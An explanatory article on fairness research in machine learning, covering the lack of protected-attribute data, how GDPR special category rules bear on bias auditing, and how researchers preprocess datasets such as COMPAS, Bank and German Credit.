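# Why fairness research lacks data on protected attributes, and what data protection law has to do with it

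## What is fairness under unawareness, and why does a fairness test need protected attributes?

Algorithmic fairness research studies whether automated systems that make or inform decisions about people treat some groups worse than others. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, and employers use them to sift job applications. Most are statistical models that learn from past decisions, so they can pick up old discrimination that their owners don't know about. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), a Dutch article on the conflict between discrimination law and data protection law, describes an organisation whose recruiters used to discriminate against women. A model trained on those recruiters' decisions may repeat them.

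To check for this, someone has to compare outcomes between groups, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. Often nobody has recorded that information. Data protection law may be part of the reason, in particular the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, though lawyers disagree about how much it hinders testing for discrimination.

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex, race, religion or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Article 9 of the GDPR bans organisations from using special category data, which includes data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Some protected attributes, such as religion, are also special categories, but age and sex are not.

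### An employer with 1,000 applicants

Suppose an employer has 1,000 job applicants, 800 from the ethnic majority and 200 from a minority. A model that does not use ethnicity as an input shortlists 400 of the majority applicants (50%) and 40 of the minority applicants (20%).

Group fairness is a family of measures that compare a system's outcomes or errors between groups like these. Write $A$ for the protected attribute (0 for the majority, 1 for the minority) and $\hat{Y}$ for the decision (1 for a place on the shortlist). The simplest measure, demographic parity, requires the same rate of favourable decisions in both groups:

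$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

The employer's model fails by 30 percentage points.

Demographic parity ignores whether the applicants could do the job. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to it on two counts. An employer can satisfy it by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. And if the groups really do differ in the outcome of interest, it rules out even a perfect predictor. Their alternative, equalised odds, brings in the true outcome $Y$, here whether the applicant would do the job well:

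$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

This means that among good candidates ($y=1$), the chance of a place is the same for every group, and likewise among weak candidates ($y=0$).

The same shortlist can pass or fail this second test, depending on who would do the job well. If exactly 400 majority applicants and 40 minority applicants would do it well, and the model shortlisted exactly those people, equalised odds holds perfectly, while demographic parity still fails by 30 points. If instead half of each group would do well, there are 100 good minority candidates but only 40 minority applicants on the shortlist, so at least 60 good minority candidates missed out. The model could still have found all 400 good majority candidates. The employer needs $Y$ to tell these cases apart, and it normally learns $Y$ only for the people it hires. Equalised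 odds is therefore harder to check than demographic parity, even when everyone's ethnicity is on file.

Without an ethnicity column, the employer can't run either check. It knows only that the model shortlisted 440 of 1,000 applicants, which is consistent with almost any split between the groups. Even if the employer knew that 200 of the applicants came from the minority, the model could have shortlisted none of them and 440 of the 800 majority applicants, a gap of 55 percentage points against the minority. It could also have shortlisted all 200 minority applicants and only 240 from the majority, a gap of 70 points against the majority.

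Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of the decision, the true outcome and the protected attribute $A$. An auditor can therefore compute them without the CVs, the code or the training data, which outsiders rarely get. But the auditor still needs data on $A$, and even full access to the model's workings cannot replace it.

### How postcode produces the gap

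Residential segregation alone can produce a 30-point gap between two ethnic groups' shortlisting rates, even when ethnicity is not among the model's inputs. Suppose the applicants come from the north and south of a city, and the model has learned from past hiring to favour northern postcodes. It shortlists 60% of northern applicants and 10% of southern ones, and within each area it treats the two groups identically.

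| | Majority applicants | Majority shortlisted | Minority applicants | Minority shortlisted | Rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 640 | 384 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| South | 160 | 16 | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Total | 800 | 400 | 200 | 40 | 50% and 20% |

The whole gap arises because four in five majority applicants live in the north and four in five minority applicants live in the south. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives a starker example with loans. There are two racial groups of 100 people each. In the first group, 70 people live in a rich neighbourhood, compared with 30 in the second, and everyone else lives in a poor neighbourhood. A lender that approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one approves 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, even though its rule doesn't use race.

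The employer in the example could easily notice the difference between north and south, but it could not tell from its own records that the difference is also one of ethnicity. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that under EU law, an apparently neutral criterion is indirect discrimination if it puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it objectively. This applies even if the organisation did not intend the disadvantage or know about it.

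### Two kinds of unawareness

Fairness through unawareness, which is easily confused with fairness under unawareness, is the practice of leaving a protected attribute out of a model in the hope of preventing discrimination. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) state it as a definition in *Counterfactual Fairness*: an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use any protected attribute in its decisions. By that definition, the employer's model is fair.

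Fairness under unawareness is the problem of measuring or improving group fairness when nobody has recorded the protected attribute. Chen and colleagues use the phrase in their title, and *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) uses it in the same sense. The 2021 paper gives the example of a bank that wants to grant loans to Black and white applicants at similar rates. The bank can check this very easily if it knows each applicant's race, but checking it without that information is a research problem. The usual workaround is to guess the attribute from a proxy such as surname or address, which introduces errors. Some papers use the term differently. In *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023), for instance, "fairness under unawareness" means simply leaving the attribute out.

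Excluding protected attributes from a model often leaves an organisation without the data to test it for fairness, since an organisation that doesn't want its model to use ethnicity may well decide never to ask for it. But American lenders, as Chen and colleagues note, may invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, on the understanding that the answer will be used only to check compliance and won't affect the outcome. A lender that does this can keep race out of its model and still measure the gap in outcomes between racial groups.

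Computer scientists have doubted from early on that leaving out the protected attribute is a good safeguard. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors call this approach "fairness through blindness" and point to redundant encoding, in which other data about a person contain the same information, as they often do. They note that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile almost certainly does not hide that a man is gay, because his friendships reveal it. Redundant encoding can do harm even if nobody knows it exists. Redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, is an old and often deliberate use of the same effect.

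The more data a system uses, the more likely it is that some of it reveals a protected attribute. Ruf and Detyniecki (2020), in *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness*, imagine a system that reads CVs and proposes starting salaries in a company that used to underpay women. Even without the gender field, a CV can reveal gender through hobbies, the gendered endings of nouns in many languages, or the age at which someone started university, if the country conscripts only men. They conclude that nobody could remove enough of these links by hand to guarantee a result free of discrimination. I know of no serious disagreement about that among fairness researchers, but policymakers have found it harder to give up the idea that removing protected attributes is enough. In 2019 the US housing department proposed to shield housing algorithms from some discrimination claims if they used neither protected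 attributes nor close substitutes for them. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, reply that the absence of such variables is not statistical evidence that an algorithm causes no disparity.

### The argument of Žliobaitė and Custers

Omitting the attribute therefore does not prevent discrimination. Žliobaitė and Custers (2016), in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination*, made an early case for the stronger claim that preventing discrimination requires the attribute. They wrote when the GDPR was new and did not yet apply. They observed that regulators wanted both decisions free of discrimination and as little collection of personal data as possible, and argued that these aims contradict each other from a computing perspective.

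Their proof is a piece of textbook statistics called omitted variable bias. Suppose hourly wages $y$ depend on years of education $x$ and, because of prejudice, on race $s$ (0 for white workers, 1 for Black workers), plus random noise $e$:

$$y = b_0 + b_1 x + \beta s + e$$

An analyst who thinks it wrong for wages to depend on race drops $s$ and fits a line through education and wages alone. The estimated value of a year of education then comes out as

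$$\hat{b}_1 = b_1 + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The second term is zero only if there was no discrimination ($\beta = 0$) or if race and education are unrelated, and collecting more records does not shrink it.

In an invented example, a year of education adds €1 to hourly pay, and Black workers earn €2 an hour less than white workers with the same education. Half the workforce is Black, with an average of 12 years of education against 14 for white workers, and the variance of education within each group is 3. The covariance between education and being Black is then −0.5, the overall variance of education is 4, and the fitted value of a year of education in the race-blind model is €1.25 instead of €1. The model's hourly pay for the average Black worker is €2.50 lower than for the average white worker. The difference in education accounts for €2.00 of that gap, and the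 other €0.50 is a quarter of the original racial penalty, which the model includes in the value of education.

*Omitted variable bias* (2015), an earlier post on Žliobaitė's website, concludes that removing the attribute is likely to amplify discrimination. That is right about people with little education, whose wages the race-blind model marks down more steeply than it should. It is too strong for the gap between the groups, which in this example falls from €4 in the original wages to €2.50 in the model. The 2016 paper more accurately says that the estimates "carry forward" discrimination. The amount carried forward depends on how well the remaining columns predict race (the quarter restored here is the squared correlation between race and education), so a model with hundreds of columns could restore nearly all of the penalty.

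The remedy in both texts is to fit the model with race included and then remove the race term, or replace it with a constant that is the same for everyone. The analyst needs race in the training records but not from new applicants. This removes only discrimination that acts as a separate deduction from wages. The €2.00 that comes through education remains, and if unequal schooling caused the difference in education, some readers will think the method removes too little.

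Kusner and colleagues give an example in which leaving out the protected attribute makes an otherwise fair model unfair. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. People of a certain race like red cars too, for unrelated reasons, but drive as safely as anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges people of that race. If it fits a linear model on both colour and race, the race term cancels out the part of the preference for red that is unrelated to driving, and the prices are fair.

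### Auditing, correcting and deciding

An organisation can use a protected attribute in three ways, which are often confused. It can audit a system by comparing outcomes between groups, without changing those outcomes. It can correct a system during training, as Žliobaitė and Custers propose. It can also use the attribute to make decisions about individual people.

The law is strictest about using protected attributes to make decisions. According to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), a decision explicitly based on a protected attribute is direct discrimination, regardless of intent. The exceptions are few and narrow, and the standard example is casting a Black actor as Othello. Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) also prohibits organisations from basing fully automated decisions with serious effects on special category data,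 unless the person has explicitly consented or a law provides for it on grounds of substantial public interest. Safeguards are required in either case.

Correction falls in between, because some methods of correction are also methods of deciding. Hardt and colleagues propose leaving the trained model unchanged and applying a different cut-off to its scores for each group. To do this, our employer would have to know every new applicant's ethnicity and let it affect the result. On its face, that is direct discrimination unless it qualifies as positive action, EU law's term for measures that make up for a group's disadvantages. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) points out that EU law allows member states to adopt such measures but does not require them to.

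American law is unsettled on the same point. Xiang and Raji discuss *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case in which the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because no Black candidates would have been promoted. The Court held that this was itself discrimination, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable. Some scholars infer that correcting an algorithm after the fact may be illegal. Others think the ruling depended on the time and money the firefighters had spent preparing for the test, and most uses of algorithms involve no similar preparation.

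Auditing raises none of these difficulties, since the attribute never affects anyone's result. An employer that counts how many people of each ethnicity are on its shortlist treats nobody differently. But the GDPR's ban on special category data applies as soon as an organisation collects or infers the data, however harmless the purpose, so auditing still needs an exception in the EU, even though it is the use least likely to conflict with discrimination law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, now provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias, where strictly necessary and under a list of conditions.

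## Which protected attributes does the law name, and which do fairness datasets record?

To check its shortlist for ethnic discrimination, an employer needs data on applicants' ethnicity. Checking for every kind of discrimination that the law forbids requires data on every protected attribute, and researchers who develop fairness methods need the same data to test them. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) listed the attributes that discrimination law protects and checked which of them appear in 36 fairness datasets, the datasets on which researchers try out fairness measures and methods. They also noted which of the available attributes researchers using these datasets had tested.

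### The legal list

Simson and colleagues treat an attribute as protected if a legal text explicitly names it as a forbidden ground of discrimination. They used eight sources. Six are human rights instruments: the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and charters or declarations from Africa, the Arab League, the Americas and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The other two are bodies of ordinary law, one from the US on lending and one from the EU on hiring. Together they yield 21 attributes in seven categories:

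- gender and sexual identity (sex, gender, sexual orientation)
- racial and ethnic origin (race, colour, ethnic origin, national origin, language, membership of a national minority)
- socioeconomic status (social origin, property, receipt of public assistance)
- religion, belief and opinion (religion, political opinion, other opinions)
- family (birth, familial status, marital status)
- disability and health conditions (disability, genetic features)
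- age

Race and religion are the only attributes listed in all eight sources. Sex is in seven, and the ASEAN declaration lists "gender" instead. Disability is in five and age in four. Sexual orientation is in only three, all from the EU or the US. Some attributes appear in only one source, such as marital status in US lending law and genetic features in the EU Charter.

An attribute can be on this list without limiting what a bank or an employer may do. The Universal Declaration and the EU Charter include property, but US lending law and EU hiring law do not, and a lender could hardly assess a loan without considering wealth. The closest thing in US lending law is its protection of people who receive public assistance. Simson and colleagues also warn that the list is incomplete. For example, it omits veteran status, which some countries protect in some sectors.

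The GDPR's special categories only partly overlap with the list. Besides the categories already mentioned, Article 9 covers political opinions and genetic data, and disability falls under health data. Article 9 does not cover property, language, marital status, sex or age, so an organisation can record them under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

### How the count works

The corpus builds on *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey by Alessandro Fabris, Stefano Messina and colleagues. The survey covers papers from 2014 to June 2021 at fairness conferences such as FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), large machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, and some older workshops. Fabris and colleagues searched the titles for fragments such as "fair", "bias" and "parit", then manually picked out the papers on fairness. From these, Simson and colleagues kept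 only studies of classification on tabular data, in which a system sorts the rows of a table, typically people, into classes, such as those who will repay a loan and those who won't.

That left 142 publications. Many of them test a method on several datasets, and popular datasets recur across publications, so the corpus contains 280 pairs of a dataset and a publication, each counted as one experiment. The first author and two research assistants searched the papers, their supplementary material and any source code they could find to identify which columns each experiment treated as protected. They managed this for 233 of the 280, sometimes by an educated guess.

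### What the datasets record and what researchers test

*Unveiling the blindspots* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024), a companion paper, gives the counts for individual attributes. The table below combines them with the legal list and Article 9 of the GDPR.

| Attribute | Legal sources that name it (of 8) | In EU hiring law? | Special category data? | Datasets that record it (of 36) | Experiments that use it (of 233) |
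|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8 | Yes | Yes | 17 | 167 |
| Religion | 8 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Sex | 7 | Yes | No | 14 | 96 |
| Gender | 3 | Yes | No | 8 | 27 |
| Disability and health | 5 | Yes | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Property | 5 | No | No | Some | Few |
| Political opinion | 4 | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 4 | Yes | No | 21 | 33 |
| Sexual orientation | 3 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Sex and gender have separate rows because Simson and colleagues kept whichever word the dataset's creators or the paper had used.

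The companion paper's chart shows 342 uses of attributes in total, since an experiment can test more than one. Race, sex and gender account for 290 of them, or 85%, and age for another 33. The other 17 attributes on the legal list account for the remaining 19. A few experiments also used attributes that none of the legal texts mention, such as body-mass index, profession and alcohol consumption.

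Religion is the most striking gap, since every legal source protects it and no dataset in the corpus records it. Fairness researchers have studied bias against Muslims in the text that language models produce, but Simson and colleagues found that they had neglected this bias in decisions that allocate something, such as a job or a loan. Many datasets contain socioeconomic attributes, but researchers mostly use them as ordinary inputs or, in the case of income, as the outcome to predict, rather than as protected attributes.

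Fairness datasets record age more often than any other attribute, yet researchers seldom test for it. Race is recorded in fewer than half the datasets but appears in 72% of the experiments, partly because two popular American datasets, Adult and COMPAS, record it. Those two appear in 153 of the 280 experiments. Both also record age, as does German Credit, the third most popular dataset, but researchers who had age data usually didn't use it.

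The restrictions on special category data explain at most part of the table. If they explained all of it, the five special category rows would be empty and the other four full. Religion, political opinion and sexual orientation fit this pattern, and disability nearly does. Race does not, and Article 9 cannot explain the neglect of property, which it does not cover. Simson and colleagues conclude that data protection law makes sensitive data harder to collect and use but does not fully account for what is missing. Even the rows that fit are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the datasets are American and the GDPR did not govern their collection. People tend to regard their religion, health and sexual orientation as private, which could lead legislators to restrict such data and, separately, lead form designers to leave the question out.

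### Where the most used datasets come from

| Dataset | Country | Date of the data | Collector | Experiments up to 2021 (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | US | 1994 | US Census Bureau | 84 |
| COMPAS | US | 2013–14 | ProPublica, from records in Broward County, Florida | 69 |
| German Credit | Germany | 1970s | A bank in southern Germany | 26 |
| Bank | Portugal | Before 2014 | A Portuguese bank | 9 |
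| Folktables | US | 2010s | US Census Bureau | 0 (released in 2021) |

Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi published Adult in 1996 as an extract from American census data. Researchers usually use it to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The COMPAS dataset takes its name from a tool that American courts use to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, compiled the data for a 2016 article on racial bias in those scores. Most papers that use the dataset test for racial bias, but very few keep all six of its racial categories.

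German Credit, which Hans Hofmann made public in 1994, covers 1,000 borrowers. Ulrike Grömping showed in 2019 that sex can't be recovered from the column that seems to record it. Of the 22 publications that Simson and colleagues checked, 10 nevertheless report extracting sex or gender from this dataset, so the counts for those two attributes probably include some experiments on a column that contains neither.

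The Bank dataset covers phone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell its customers long-term deposits. Simson and colleagues date the calls to the late 2010s, but they must be older, since the paper introducing the data appeared in 2014. Frances Ding and colleagues built Folktables, the newest of the five, from the American Community Survey to replace Adult. Its largest table has 3.2 million rows, about a hundred times as many as Adult.

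Of the 30 datasets in the corpus that come from a single continent, *Unveiling the blindspots* places 21 in North America, 5 in Europe, 2 in Asia and 2 in South America. The skew is at least as strong in the experiments. Four American datasets (Adult, COMPAS, Communities and Crime, and Law School) account for 177 of the 280 experiments, or 63%, while the European datasets German Credit and Bank together account for 35. The companion paper reports that European data contain hardly any information on race. An organisation in the EU that wants to apply this research therefore lacks the race data on which most of it depends.

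### Evidence since 2021

Because the corpus ends in June 2021, Simson and colleagues also checked a smaller set of papers from 2023. They took FAccT and International Conference on Machine Learning papers with "fair" in the title and kept the quantitative studies of group fairness, this time allowing any kind of data or task. Eight of the ten most popular datasets were the same as before. Adult was still first, with 13 of about 64 uses, Folktables entered in second place with 10, and COMPAS was third with 8.

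The combined share of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit fell from 64% to 39%. Folktables accounts for much of that change, and like Adult it consists of American census data. The choice of attributes changed less. Simson and colleagues found isolated experiments on sexual orientation, property and disability, and none on religion. The check covers only two conferences and will have missed any paper without the word "fair" in its title, but it agrees with an earlier count by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, which Simson and colleagues cite. That count found that papers at two fairness conferences mentioned race and gender about ten times as often as religion, disability, socioeconomic status or sexual orientation.

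*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, October 2025) presents a newer collection, FairGround, which has 44 tabular datasets and software that loads them in a standard form. The paper reports that nearly 60% of the datasets come from the US. However, it counts each version of a dataset separately, so the 44 include four versions of Bank, four of German Credit and ten tables from Folktables. Without the duplicates there are 22 sources, three of which are synthetic (artificially generated). Of the 19 real ones, ten are wholly American and five wholly European.

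FairGround does not independently confirm the earlier counts, because it started from the same 2022 survey and added Folktables. A dataset that first appeared in 2023, for example, would not be in it. It does add detail about which attributes go with which datasets. Its published lists of recommended datasets name the attributes to test for each one, and these include race, sex, age, ethnicity, citizenship, marital status and family finances. None of the lists include religion, disability or sexual orientation, but they give only a selection of attributes for each dataset, so the data may have columns they don't mention. FairGround contains plenty of medical information, including data on heart disease and a large survey of health spending. But for the heart disease data and a second cardiology dataset, the attribute to test is sex, and the patients' state of health is used only for the prediction.

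Protected attributes can also go missing when data are released, as happened with one dataset that FairGround rejected. Researchers had used data from an international project on warfarin, a blood thinner, to study how well algorithms choose doses. The project collected the demographic details of thousands of patients, but the public files omit them.

### European datasets and the date of the GDPR

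In early 2024, Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues searched a catalogue of more than 200 fairness datasets for a European one that could replace the popular three (*Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, 2024). They wanted open tabular data about Europeans, no more than 25 years old, with an outcome clearly good or bad for the person concerned. Only 22 datasets had the right format and the right kind of outcome. Of these, 14 contained American data and three were European. One of the European datasets held data from the last century, and another, an extract from the 2001 Dutch census, is available only on application.

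That left Student Performance, a 2008 dataset on pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools, which turned out to be a poor test case. Models trained on it treat boys and girls almost equally by the most common measures, so there is little bias to correct. The other attribute researchers usually test is age, and older pupils are mostly those who have failed a year. Legast and colleagues doubt that age should count as protected here, because it is reasonable to use past failure to predict exam results.

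Legast and colleagues attribute the dominance of American data partly to the worldwide influence of the US and partly to differences in privacy culture and legislation. They did not test that explanation, and the age of the European data complicates it. The five wholly European sources in FairGround are all older than the GDPR, so it cannot have determined which columns they have. They are Nursery (Slovenian, 1989), German Credit (published in 1994), the Dutch census of 2001, Student Performance (2008) and Bank (2014).

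An older law might have kept sensitive attributes out of the European datasets. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive that already banned most use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sex life unless an exception applied. For the five European sources, FairGround lists age, sex, marital status, citizenship, foreign-worker status, parents' occupation and family finances, none of which is special category data. The directive could explain this, but so could a bank or school recording only what it needed. German Credit and Nursery have the same gap even though they are older than the directive, which favours the second explanation, but two datasets are weak evidence.

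The GDPR's larger effect may have been to discourage European banks, employers and public bodies from releasing data since 2018. That would explain why this collection has no European datasets from after that date. But the gap could also exist because computer scientists were content to use Adult and COMPAS, and a list of existing datasets can't show which explanation is right.

### Do results for race carry over to other attributes?

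The missing attributes would matter less if a method that works for race also worked for religion or disability. Many papers on group fairness assume something like this. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, notes that papers often begin by defining $A$ as "the protected attribute (e.g., race or gender)" and then use the same method for any attribute. Wang accepts that this is sometimes fine, for example when measuring a pay gap, but argues that researchers should justify it each time they apply a method from one attribute to another.

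American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender, so a correction that weakens the influence of postcode could shrink a racial gap without affecting a gender gap. Age also changes predictably, while gender can change unpredictably, so a label copied from an old record can be wrong in different ways for different attributes.

Legast and colleagues provide some experimental evidence on this. They trained models on Adult, COMPAS and Student Performance using one bias correction method, which enforces a chosen degree of demographic parity. Without correction, the Adult model was already close to fair on their measures, and correction generally brought it closer. On COMPAS, mild and moderate correction made the group measures worse, and they improved only at the strongest settings, where accuracy dropped sharply. For both datasets the results were similar for sex and race,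 which counts in favour of treating the two alike. On Student Performance the results differed by attribute, because the uncorrected model had almost no gap between the sexes but a large gap by age. Correction never narrowed the gap between the sexes, while even the weakest correction removed most of the age gap.

The FairGround experiments are much larger. Simson and colleagues combined the 44 datasets with their available attributes to get 136 test cases. They ran seven correction methods and an uncorrected model five times on each case, for 5,440 models in all. No method was consistently the best. They then tried to use the properties of a test case to predict how well each method would do. One property mattered for every method, namely how accurately a separate model could guess the protected attribute from the remaining columns.

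How easily a protected attribute can be guessed from the other columns in a dataset differs from one attribute to another, and researchers can measure it only when they have the attribute. In a file with surnames and postcodes, religion may be easy to guess in one country and nearly impossible in another, and many disabilities may be impossible to guess from the other columns. None of the 36 datasets in the 2024 corpus has a religion column, and no experiment in the corpus used disability, so fairness researchers have had little basis for predicting which of their methods would work for either.

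## What do researchers do with the protected attributes they have?

When a dataset records a protected attribute such as race, researchers rarely use all of it. They often delete or merge the smaller groups during preprocessing, when they clean and recode the data before training a model. Many papers do not explain these choices. Simson and colleagues examined these habits in the same 142 publications they had searched for protected attributes, with detailed case studies of the COMPAS and Bank datasets.

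### COMPAS: from six racial groups to two

The COMPAS dataset sorts defendants into six racial groups: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Simson and colleagues could determine how researchers had handled these groups in 59 of the 69 publications that used the dataset, and they found eight different approaches. In 38 papers, researchers discarded some groups, most often everyone who was neither African-American nor Caucasian. In 20 they merged groups, for example into "African-American" and "Other", and in one they kept all six.

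Of the 59 papers, 53 ended up with exactly two groups. Asian and Native American people appear as separate groups only in the paper that used the full data. The version of the COMPAS file in FairGround, the later collection by Simson and colleagues, has 6,172 defendants. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) keeps only the two largest racial groups, which leaves 5,278 defendants and excludes about one in seven.

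Data protection law cannot explain this. Article 9 of the GDPR places the same restrictions on a record that someone is Asian as on a record that someone is white, so a researcher who is allowed to use one is also allowed to use the other.

Comparing only two groups is sometimes reasonable. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) recounts ProPublica's original finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend were rated higher-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants who did not reoffend. Checking that claim requires data on only those two groups. A two-group comparison is harder to defend in a paper that offers a general method for correcting racial bias, because a court that uses the method will also score Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants.

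### What merging hides

The employer's model shortlisted 50% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants. The 200 minority applicants could come from two communities of 100 people each, which the model could have treated very differently.

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| First minority community | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Second minority community | 100 | 5 | 5% |
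| Both minority communities merged | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The rate for a merged group is the average of the separate rates, weighted by size:

$$r = \frac{n_1 r_1 + n_2 r_2}{n_1 + n_2} = \frac{100 \times 0.35 + 100 \times 0.05}{200} = 0.20$$

With more than two groups, researchers often measure demographic parity as the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Merging or deleting groups can shrink this gap or leave it unchanged, but never widen it. A merged group's rate is an average of the original groups' rates, so it lies between them. Here the gap is 45 points with three groups, 30 points after merging the two communities, and 15 points after deleting the second one.

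Correcting the gap between the merged group and the majority can widen the gap between the two communities. If the employer adds 55 people from the first community and 5 from the second to its shortlist, half of the merged group is on it, the same share as for the majority. Demographic parity then holds between the merged group and the majority, although the rate is 90% in one community and 10% in the other.

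Testing attributes one at a time causes a similar problem. Grazioso and colleagues describe what Michael Kearns and colleagues called fairness gerrymandering, in which a model satisfies a fairness measure for each protected attribute separately but badly fails it for a combination, such as Black women. Testing every combination avoids this, but the number of groups grows quickly. Six racial groups, two sexes and three age bands make 36 groups, many of them too small to measure reliably.

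### One Bank dataset in seven versions

Nine papers in the corpus used Bank, a dataset of a Portuguese bank's calls to sell deposits. The official source offers four files under that name, and the nine papers between them used two, one with 45,211 calls and 17 columns and the other with 41,188 calls and 21 columns. Most of the papers treated age as the protected attribute, but some used marital status or job, and one used both age and job.

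Researchers who chose age split the customers into two groups in three different ways. One split puts everyone aged 25 to 59 in one group and everyone younger or older in the other. A model that favours pensioners and neglects students could look fair under that split, for the reason given above.

Counting only the file, the attribute and the split, the nine papers produced seven different versions of the "same" dataset. Simson and colleagues then tested whether the differences matter. On each version they trained 13 ordinary models, 12 from a software library called AutoGluon and one logistic regression, and repeated this for ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. They ranked the models in two ways:

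- by F1 score, a measure of predictive accuracy that combines the share of predicted buyers who did buy with the share of actual buyers the model found
- by equalised odds difference, which in their formula covers only the customers who did buy, and is the gap between groups in the share of buyers the model found

To compare the ranking on one version with the ranking on another, they used Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ models, where $d_i$ is the number of places that model $i$ moves between the two rankings, and with no ties, it is

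$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation equals 1 if two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across pairs of versions, the average correlation was 0.75 for F1 score and 0.04 for fairness, and some of the fairness correlations were negative.

Someone who picks the most accurate of the 13 models on one version of Bank will therefore usually have a good model on the others, but picking the fairest gives them almost no information about which model is fairest on another version. If the two rankings were unrelated, the fairest model on the first version would on average come seventh on the second, and would have a one in 13 chance of coming first again. In one comparison the second-fairest model became the second least fair, a move of ten places that by itself lowers the correlation by 0.27. The fairest and least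 fair models on a version differed by an average of 10 percentage points in the size of the gap, so the choice between models is not trivial.

Some of this instability is expected, because a model that is fair by age need not be fair by marital status, and the average of 0.04 mixes pairs of versions that protect different attributes with pairs that differ only in the file or the age split. Chance probably adds to it. Rankings by demographic parity were more stable than rankings by equalised odds, and Simson and colleagues explain that demographic parity uses every customer in the test set, while equalised odds uses only the buyers. But they found similar instability when they repeated the exercise with methods designed for fairness, using accuracy and a ratio-based version of demographic parity. Two papers that each report a fairest method "on Bank" may therefore not be comparable.

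### The sex column in German Credit

The ten papers that report extracting sex or gender from German Credit made an understandable mistake. The original documentation at the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets, calls the column they used "Personal status and sex", and the column's codes include one for divorced or separated men.

Those codes are wrong. The widely used version has "severe errors in the coding information", according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for the corrected data, *South German Credit* (2019). In the corrected coding, single men share a code with women who are not single, so researchers can't tell the two groups apart. A paper that reports a gender gap from this column has measured a gap between two mixed groups, and any method that appeared to close the gender gap closed that one instead.

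The belief persists, although the correction has been public since November 2019. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), a comparison of correction methods, lists gender or age as the attribute researchers often use with German Credit. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) describes the dataset as a common test for gender bias in credit scoring. By contrast, FairGround's recommended lists pair its German Credit files only with age and foreign-worker status.

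### What the papers leave out

Simson and colleagues could spot the error because the ten papers stated where their data on sex came from. Readers often can't make such checks. Of the 280 experiments, 262 involved training a predictive model. For 41 of these (16%), the published information was not enough to establish what the model predicted, and for 23 (9%) it was not enough to establish the protected attribute. The input columns were the least well documented. Simson and colleagues could not reconstruct them for 98 experiments and had to guess for another 34, together half of the 262.

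Source code would answer most of these questions, but it was available for only 108 of the 280 experiments (39%). Simson and colleagues did not count code that implemented a new method without reproducing the paper's analysis.

When researchers name a dataset but don't share their code, it can be unclear which version of the data they used. FairGround excludes three versions of COMPAS that other researchers had used, one of them an unofficial copy from the website Kaggle, because its developers could not tell how these versions differed from ProPublica's original.

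### Why do researchers reduce attributes to two groups?

Simson and colleagues offer several explanations, some of them openly tentative. They "speculate" that two groups are more practical for developing new methods and make it simpler to compare methods on a benchmark. Because the omitted groups are always the smaller ones, they infer that researchers worry about unstable results. They also mention privacy as an occasional reason.

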